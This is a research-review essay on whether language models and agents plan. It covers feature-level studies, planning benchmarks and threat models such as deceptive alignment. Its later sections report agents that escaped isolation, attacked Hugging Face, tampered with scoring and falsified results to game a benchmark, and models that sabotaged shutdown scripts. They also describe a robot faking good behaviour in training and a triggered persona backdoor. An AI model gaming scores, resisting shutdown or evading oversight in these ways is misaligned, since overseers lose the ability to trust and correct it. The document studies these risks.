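The simplest demonstration in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an" seems to have anticipated "accountant". The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on many such sentences. All of them nearly always wrote "a" where it was correct, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The larger models wrote it more often as their size increased, and the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it.

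Using transcoders, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model chose the article. These led to features for saying "a" or "an", which raised the probability of "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences that a model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences it had got wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

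The "accountant" features influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate steps that connect the noun with its article. Each feature also adds directly to the scores of possible next tokens, so an "accountant" feature could raise the score of "an" merely as a side effect. Suppose it adds 0.2 to that score directly and also activates an intermediate feature that adds 2. An ordinary edit changes both contributions, but if the experimenter freezes the intermediate feature, the edit changes only the direct 0.2. When the researchers froze all the model's other features while editing the "accountant" ones, the effects became much weaker.

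A second task makes it less likely that the model treats "an accountant" as a stock phrase, like one long word. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose between "is" and "are" based on the number it will write next. The largest model used features for the answer in this task too. Smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "are".

In both tasks the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences. The rule that "an" goes before a vowel is stored in the weights, but the model has to infer the noun "accountant" from the sentence so far. That fits the definition of a plan representation, although the plan is only two words long.

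### Couplets and code in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both of the study's criteria at any point in the line. Features for "habit" affected the text only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sounds "t" and "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The researchers concluded that the model was improvising.

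The researchers found more planning in code. From a set of basic Python exercises, they took the first 60 that the model could solve, classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second element.

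Another example is less convincing. The model had to find the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for "2" made it write a wrong recursive formula instead, a result that meets the precursor-influence criterion. But the earliest such feature was on the word "find" in the instructions, before the words that name the problem. At that point, a model that processes text from left to right has no information about which formula it will need. The feature may have mattered for some other reason, and suppressing it may then have disrupted the later computation.

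The researchers also compared this instruction-tuned model, which had been trained further to follow requests, with its base version. The base version solved all 11 exercises classified as improvisation but only 7 of the 13 classified as planning. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model gave the correct answer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to improve the model's selection of a target rather than create its ability to have one.

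### Changing the rhyme

In other experiments on couplets, researchers have edited the rhyming sound rather than a particular word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they strengthened the features for a new sound at the end of the first line and weakened those for the old one. The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without the edit, it produced the normal rhyme about 60% of the time. This result meets the paper's definition of forward planning.

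To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the edited line and the original, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the edited line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the edited line than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. In the larger models they tested, the researchers did find features that prepare short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

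In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues got much more positive results from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with each ending. They added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did.

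The researchers tested backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model has no sign that it is completing a poem, so if it writes "trick" unusually often, the line must have been written to lead to that sound. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines that a model had written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as reliably as normal lines led to the old one. When the researchers steered this example towards "-ain", the preferred ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain", so steering had changed the line before the rhyming word.

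*Where's the Plan?* examines where in the text the information that controls the rhyme is located. It uses pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copies activations from one run into the other. The table gives the percentage of lines that took the other rhyme after the activations of all layers at one token were copied.

| Model | Copied at the rhyming word | Copied at the line break |
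|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break to produce the rhyme. Around layer 30, control of the rhyme passed from the word before the line break to the line break itself, and copying just five attention heads reproduced most of the effect. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also read the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there barely affected the rhyme. Each model's percentages come from only five pairs of lines, but the contrast is too large for this to matter much.

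### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers edit the model's activations. Suppose a model improvises, looking back at "fright" only when it needs a rhyme. If an experimenter makes the activations at "fright" resemble those for "fear", the model will end its line with a word like "appear" even though it didn't plan ahead. A successful edit at the word to be rhymed therefore shows that the model reads the sound from there, but not when it does so. Maar and colleagues steered most of their models at this word, so their case for planning depends on the changes to the rest of the line.

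An edit at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own. The studies largely agree on this point, as Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect there in Gemma-3-27B. They found one in the older Gemma2 9B too, which the other study didn't include. But a model without a plan at the line break could still plan by rereading the sound of the first line at each step and letting it influence every word. Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B do something close to this. They read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but what they read affects word choice mainly near the end of the second line.

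*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how easily the position of an intervention can mislead. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing features for one rhyme and injecting "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.457, but only when the edit was made at the last token before the rhyming word. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the result from Claude. A correction in July 2026 added that the same edit does nothing at the line break. By the definitions of Nainani and colleagues, an effect that appears only just before the target is improvisation.

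The criteria also count different things as targets. Future-token encoding requires a particular token, so the features for "t" and "et" in Gemma-2-2B don't qualify. Averaging over many lines with the same ending does pick out this kind of information about sound. The small Gemma model could therefore fail one test while a very similar model passes the other, without any contradiction. The difference is even clearer with "an accountant". Precursor influence requires a change in some token between the next one and the target, and there is no token between "an" and "accountant", so this example can't count under that definition even though it is the best evidence of planning under the other.

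The results on backward planning in couplets are the hardest to reconcile, probably in part because the tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance when nothing else suggests that rhyme. In the Qwen-3 experiment, the researchers kept steering the model towards the rhyme and tested whether the line made a further difference, so they might have missed a weak effect. They also chose which features to edit using a rule that they acknowledge misses many relevant ones. Using averaged activations avoids this selection, but it may change other things along with the rhyme.

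Larger models did better in most of these studies, and instruction-tuned models usually did better than base models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests a reason why planning should be hard to learn from ordinary text. During training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the text and continues from there. In reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which might encourage more planning, though the paper didn't test this.

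### How much of a plan this is

A model is planning when it represents a line's ending and that representation shapes the words before it. Claude's couplet is the best example. The case is weaker when the model represents only a sound. Suppose it has just read a line ending in "-ight". In poetry, the next line may often contain words like "golden", so a model could learn to prefer those words after that sound without representing "light" or any other ending. This would be compiled lookahead, and it could pass the test in which the model has to complete a line without seeing the one before. Injecting "green" avoids most of this problem, because "green" doesn't rhyme with the first line and the model still chooses words that lead to it.

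None of this demonstrates search. Claude represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the line, and suppressing one led it to use the other, so it had more than one ending available. But the carrot in the first line could have favoured "rabbit" by simple association. To show that the model compares endings, an experimenter would have to make one ending lead to a worse line without weakening its association with the first line, then check whether that ending's features become less active before the model starts writing. The base version of Gemma-2-2B also had two targets for its formula and followed the wrong one.

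The target words are also close. "Rabbit" was six words away counting from the first word of the line, or seven from the line break, and "accountant" was two words away. There is less evidence of lookahead in ordinary prose. *Where's the Plan?* found that simple probes on general text predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guessing common words did. *ParaScopes* (2025) estimates the range at five to ten tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters. These are probe results, so they don't measure how far ahead a model plans.

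The range of a model's foresight depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks' activations contained information mainly about the next few tokens when the networks wrote text from an artificial grammar, but about much more distant tokens when they had to find a path. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast within written reasoning, with longer foresight only in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. Such a pattern can make later tokens predictable without any planning.

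*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) comes closer to measuring search itself, by having models find paths through a graph within a single pass. A small eight-layer network learned to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o, which is vastly larger, reached five steps after additional training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples. The stronger models improved more in the number of branches they could handle than in depth. Newer models may do better, but at these depths a single pass can't contain a long plan, so a model that needs one has to write some of it down.

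## Language-model agents: planning tasks, written plans and conduct at work

A language model that writes its plan down doesn't have to work out the whole plan in a single forward pass. Suppose a model is choosing a route for the delivery robot. It writes that the east corridor is closed, that the lift would take four minutes and that the west corridor would take six, and then it recommends the lift. Each sentence needs only a short prediction, and later passes can use the results because they are in the text. The model has searched by generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting one, even if it doesn't search within any single pass.

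A model can write out quite a large search as text. With three options at each of six steps, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 positions to consider. At 20 tokens per position, a model that could predict only one step at a time could describe them all in about 22,000 tokens.

An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model writes and adds the results to the model's text. Definitions vary, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's stresses independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Under either definition, the agent can act, see what happened and revise its plan. It can also use trial and error instead of prediction. For example, a coding agent can change a line, run the tests and undo the change if they fail, which works even if the agent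 couldn't predict what the change would do.

Written reasoning can also be routine. An agent might start every repair with the same list: reproduce the error, find the cause, fix it and run the tests. The list is a plan representation, but the agent may never have compared it with another plan.

### Planning problems with the names changed

Researchers often test planning with problems written in a formal language called PDDL. Each problem description lists the facts about a situation and the available actions. For each action, it states what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards, so it supplies the transition model. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. To stop a language model from relying on familiar words, researchers replace names such as "stack" and "clear" with meaningless ones. This doesn't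 change the problem or its solutions, and it doesn't affect a conventional planning program.

Early language models did very badly on these problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) described progress on PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022, as surprisingly slow. o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, did much better but was still far from solving the whole set. Later models nearly solved it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them with disguised names, without help from a planning program.

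PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each model and the best of three conventional planners solved.

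| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

The proportional drop is much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro (6%) than for DeepSeek-R1 (41%). Differences of a few tasks mean little, since Gemini 3 Pro solved four more block problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

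Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 block problems with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the names replaced. It solved 27 problems with the ordinary names and 16 with every name replaced. It also had much less room to reason than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the experimenters limited it to 2,048 tokens and asked it to return only the list of actions. Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens.

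A drop like this shows that the model was using the names, but not that it was remembering solutions, because names also help a reader keep track of what each action does. A person who plans well would probably make more mistakes at chess if random letters replaced the pieces. The errors in Debnath and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation, because the additional failures were malformed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold. A system that is wrong about what an action requires will plan badly no matter how well it searches.

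A score that doesn't drop under random names is also hard to interpret, because the model may recognise a problem by its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains despite their random names, but never the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, though, because it solved seven fewer tasks under random names in both groups, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

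A general rule is a more serious alternative explanation. In the block problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This procedure solves any such problem without looking ahead and moves each block at most twice. It works equally well under random names, and with hundreds of blocks it produces a very long plan. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps and came from a domain about operating a lift, where collecting and delivering the passengers one at a time is enough. The length of a plan is therefore weak evidence of how much search produced it.

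Sokoban is a better test, because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban levels with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The model recognised the game, but recognising it doesn't solve a new level, and there is no simple procedure like the one for blocks. The 14 levels solved with random names are better evidence of lookahead than the hundreds of blocks, although good learned heuristics might still solve some of them.

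### Map and plan inside an agent

Planning benchmarks score only the finished plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined the model's internal representations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, and its task was to move through a grid towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The agent saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time, reasoning in writing before each step.

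On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its steps lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest grids and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This rules out a fixed bias such as preferring to go right, but not a rule like "head for the goal and go round any wall", which applies equally to a rotated grid.

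Another change was closer to a revaluation test. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to associate keys with progress in training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The agent mostly responded to the new situation, but something like a cached value for keys sometimes influenced it.

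They looked for a map by training probes on the activations at the last few tokens before the agent began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, each probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. A small neural network was about 70% accurate, while a linear probe reached only 39% on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but the walls were much less clear. The agent could use such a map to work out roughly which way to go, but not how to get round an obstacle.

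They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten steps all at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted step to work out the next. Reasoning affected the map and the plan differently:

| Decoded from the activations | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| First step | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The decoder did better with activations from before reasoning, getting all of the first five steps right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing, which would do so 0.1% of the time, is a weak baseline because routes tend to continue in a straight line. If the agent kept its direction 65% of the time, a decoder with no information beyond the first step could repeat that step and get all five right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4% of cases.

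Arghal and colleagues think reasoning makes the model's activations encode less about the general layout and more about the next step. The model may also have stored the route in the text, which it can reread, rather than in its activations. In either case, a probe that finds no long plan just before an action doesn't show that the agent has none.

It isn't clear whether the agent uses the decoded map. Among the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the map, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty picture of the grid. But several directions are often equally good, so some wrong steps would be right by chance even on an unrelated map. Overall, the agent's steps fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). In preliminary patching experiments, editing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had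 read the map had no effect on the agent's choices. Edits changed its choices only when made across all layers at once, and only at the tokens of the grid itself or just before the action.

### Ability and effort

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the ability it has. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these by judging the agent against its own apparent picture of the grid. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measured ability separately. They define goal-directedness as

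GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the agent's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from random choices, and R* is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading of a 10 cm block was typically off by 1 cm. Averaging 16 readings would reduce the error to 0.25 cm. The experimenters first tested how accurately a model measured a block when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it should be able to build with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's actual ones 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

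Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, took one reading of each block and wrote that it should probably take more, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

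Some of the tasks measured persistence quite directly. In one, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Another replaced a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used their abilities almost fully in that task, although neither was perfect.

A high score doesn't imply planning, because a lookup table that always did as well as its abilities allowed would also score 1. A low score can have several causes. A model might fail to work out how the smaller jobs fit together, which would be a failure of planning, though its written reasoning nearly always showed the right general approach. Training may also have given it another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which it balances against the stated one.

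### Does the written plan drive the action?

If an agent writes a plan and then follows it, the text may have determined the action, or the network may have already selected the action and then generated a plausible account of it. Reading the text can't show which happened, for the same reason that decoding information from a network with an accurate probe can't show that the network uses that information.

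The causal test is to change the text. Suppose the agent has written "the east corridor is closed, so I'll take the lift". An experimenter replaces "closed" with "open" and "the lift" with "that corridor", and lets the agent continue. If it now drives east, the written plan controlled its choice. Some changes would happen after any edit, so the experimenter also needs a control in which the wording changes but the plan doesn't:

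effect = P(new action | changed plan) − P(new action | reworded plan).

If these probabilities are 70% and 10%, the plan's content accounts for a difference of 60 percentage points. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the agent might have ignored the written plan, or it might have checked it, noticed that the edited sentence contradicts the floor plan, and corrected it.

Removing the reasoning altogether is a cruder test, because an agent that then fails may have needed either the content of the text or just the extra passes through the network that writing allows. Replacing the text with the same amount of meaningless filler would help distinguish these explanations. Even if changing the written plan greatly changes the agent's behaviour, this shows only that the agent follows what it has written, which could be a memorised itinerary that it copied out at the start.

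The evidence from current models is mostly less direct. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in a June progress report that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in the problems it was given. We would expect this if the written reasoning helps the model solve the problems, though some of the extra text may have been used to keep track of the strange symbols. The patching results of Arghal and colleagues don't settle whether the written reasoning helps, since they changed activations and not the text.

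Written reasoning is therefore a reasonable place to look for search on hard problems, but on an easy problem the model may choose its action in a single pass and write an explanation anyway.

### What long tasks require

Agents are completing longer and longer tasks. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define as how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

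The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An agent can lengthen its time horizon by correcting its mistakes, without looking any further ahead, so the time horizon does not measure how far ahead it can plan. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake is fatal, it finishes in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices each mistake and can retry the step once, a step fails only once in 10,000 times, and it finishes in about 99% of attempts.

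Training on similar tasks can also lengthen the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in an earlier version of the test fell in the range that mattered most, and that many of these were the kinds of task developers were already training for. An agent that has practised hundreds of similar jobs may know what to do next at each stage.

The November report also included tasks that are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. We would expect this gap if agents depend heavily on feedback such as test results. But developers can also train models more easily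 on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that extra training would produce the same gap.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could get passing scores on tasks they couldn't complete.

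The agents clearly showed persistence and plasticity. They kept working for days after concluding that the intended solution was impossible. To get a passing score, they tried to change the task, the record of their work and the scoring, and when one approach stalled they put more effort into another. When the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising, hundreds of agents left other projects to join it.

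The agents' expectations are better evidence of planning. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers the benchmark required. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they held back and looked for ways to make the answers seem legitimate. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. The agents had inferred it from a published description of the benchmark, and their choices depended on what they predicted it would do.

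Some agents also risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One coordinating agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, either directly or through others. In those cases a written plan existed before the agents who carried it out saw it, so it probably influenced what they did.

Trained routine could still explain much of this. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so training may have rewarded some of the same conduct. METR had already found in its June report that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them or appear to. Even in the rush to join the attack, agents could have acted without each weighing the consequences. METR found a general inclination to help peers, and an agent that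 joined whatever most of the others were doing would have behaved much the same.

The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, which makes them much more informative than a list of actions. In many of them, an agent considers an option, predicts a problem and chooses something else. But readers can't tell from them how much of that reasoning was new and how much repeated a pattern that training had rewarded. Agents had also falsified actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR saw this only on a small scale. Because there was so much material, METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

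An experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers could restart agents from the same point, tell some of them that the scorer looks only at the final answer, and see whether they stop trying to make their answers look legitimate. They could also search the training records for similar episodes and construct a situation in which the familiar response would fail. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

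## Which threat models need planning

It is unclear from the records of the attack on Hugging Face whether OpenAI's agents planned their way in or followed routines that training had rewarded. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, but it matters more for predicting what similar agents will do next, because a new defence may stop an agent that follows a routine but not one that can plan a way round it. Its importance also depends on the threat model, the account of how an AI system would come to do serious harm.

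### Optimisers and deceptive alignment

The threat model that relies most directly on planning comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

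Training is also a search, through possible weights. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is called a mesa-optimiser. It compares its options by a mesa-objective, which may differ from the objective used in training. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a purely behavioural definition of an optimiser wouldn't help predict how often training will produce one, because that requires knowing what an optimiser looks like inside.

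Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that diverse environments favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy, and it takes f(x) bits to build a network that can supply x bits of its own whenever it acts. Each situation then gets

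(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and they assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search costs 50 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, a network of pure heuristics gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, while one that puts everything into search gets only 20. With 100 kinds, the heuristics get 10 bits each and search still gets 20.

The argument is weak because it assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. A single rule can take a delivery robot between any two squares of an open hall, and real situations can often share a rule in this way. The paper also suggests that penalising slow computation would push training towards heuristics worked out in advance.

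In the paper's account of deceptive alignment, a system uses search to work out that behaving well during training will let it pursue a different goal later. For example, a robot's own goal might be to reach corner B of a grid, although training rewards corner A. The robot will do the task five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two attempts. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three.

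To prefer the deceptive plan, the robot must have a goal that extends to what happens after training changes its weights. It must also understand that training is selecting for A, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage such a long-lasting goal.

Ordinary training never rewards this robot for going to B on the last three attempts, so it doesn't directly reinforce that choice as a habit. The robot has to derive the choice by comparing plans. But someone could deliberately train in a similar pattern. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) fine-tuned a model on data in which it spoke as Adolf Hitler only when a trigger was present. A stored rule can therefore produce good behaviour in one setting and bad behaviour in another without any strategy.

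Deceptive alignment is worrying mainly because a planner could respond to safeguards absent from its training. The main objection is that it requires many conditions to hold at once, and behaviour that seems to show them may have a simpler explanation. Graham and colleagues, for example, discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task.

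Even Hubinger and colleagues treat search as a proxy for their real concern, steady optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such optimisation.

### Planning as one condition among several

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concentrates on systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises it, means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy.

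In a later essay, Carlsmith separates the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives. Leela's chess network, for example, can represent a forced checkmate and still rank another move higher. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and its search must include seeking power in ways its developers didn't intend.

The AI also has to care, at least in part, about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful, and seeking power has to look better to it than the best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, likes her present life, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. A good planner might consider the theft in detail and still reject it.

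Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of the conditions on planning and motivation, because companies want AI workers that can complete long projects. The argument that seeking power would be rational for those systems is much less clear, unless one of them could take over very easily.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, treats goal-directed agency as a matter of degree. He asks how far a system understands that it is part of the world, considers a wide range of plans, judges them by their outcomes, takes account of large-scale and distant effects, acts as a unified whole, and adapts when circumstances change. The map robot compares routes and adapts to closures, but its plans don't account for effects beyond the building. A coding agent might score higher on self-awareness and lower on unity.

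Ngo's scales suit mixed systems better than a yes-or-no definition does. But they have no units or threshold, so two assessors could agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Ngo also doubts that "explicit representation" of an objective is a clear idea, since it is hard to say what a human brain represents explicitly.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser?

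Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Here is how it compares with each part of the 2019 definition.

| Part of the definition | Evidence from the Sokoban network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces the system | Model-free reinforcement learning set its weights | Met |
| The search is internal | Routes form in its activations before the player moves | Met |
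| It searches a space of options | It extends and drops rival routes for a box, but nobody has found it comparing solutions to a whole level | Partly met |
| It looks for options that score highly | The route with the strongest activation wins, but timing and built-in biases affect the strength | Partly met |
| It explicitly represents an objective function | Targets raise activations and obstacles lower them, but no known component scores whole plans | Disputed |

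The network produces its estimate of future reward alongside the move, so the estimate is better understood as a description of the plan than as the missing objective function used to select it.

The better candidate is the pattern of activations that builds the routes. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of talk slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls this "sort of a value function", which seems about right. But when two routes are equally good, the network's choice can depend on a slight bias in its weights towards one direction, which is unrelated to the quality of the plans.

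Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the learned objective leaves out the training objective's penalty for each step, and that this difference is harmless. But since the network tends to choose short routes, one could equally say that it has the right objective and a rough method of pursuing it. We can't tell from the evidence which description is correct, because the network's objective and method are parts of the same mechanism.

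The network is a convincing example of learned search, but whether it is a mesa-optimiser is debatable. It has little to do with deceptive alignment, because researchers have not found any representation in it of the training process or of a goal beyond the current level.

### Habits that serve the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation needs much less. It occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its developers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

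They discuss the example as a possible failure of a mesa-optimiser, but a robot that always turns towards red would fail in the same way, as would a cached policy whose entries include the colour. The language-model agent that kept fetching a useless key may be a mild case of this failure. A system can also cause harm without understanding its effects. Ngo imagines an agent that accumulates power by trading shares very successfully, without understanding how this affects society.

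The case for taking this threat seriously is that its assumptions often hold. Training data often fail to distinguish the intended goal from something correlated with it, and skills often carry over to new settings. The main objection is that a system with only a misdirected habit has no strategy for resisting correction. Once developers see the robot approaching red fire extinguishers, they can add blue doors to its training, and the robot won't fake the corrected behavior.

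That objection assumes that somebody notices the error in time. An error shared by thousands of copies of an agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. Training that rewards results regardless of how an agent gets them may also reward hiding mistakes, and the agent can then learn concealment as another habit.

### Failures without a consistent goal

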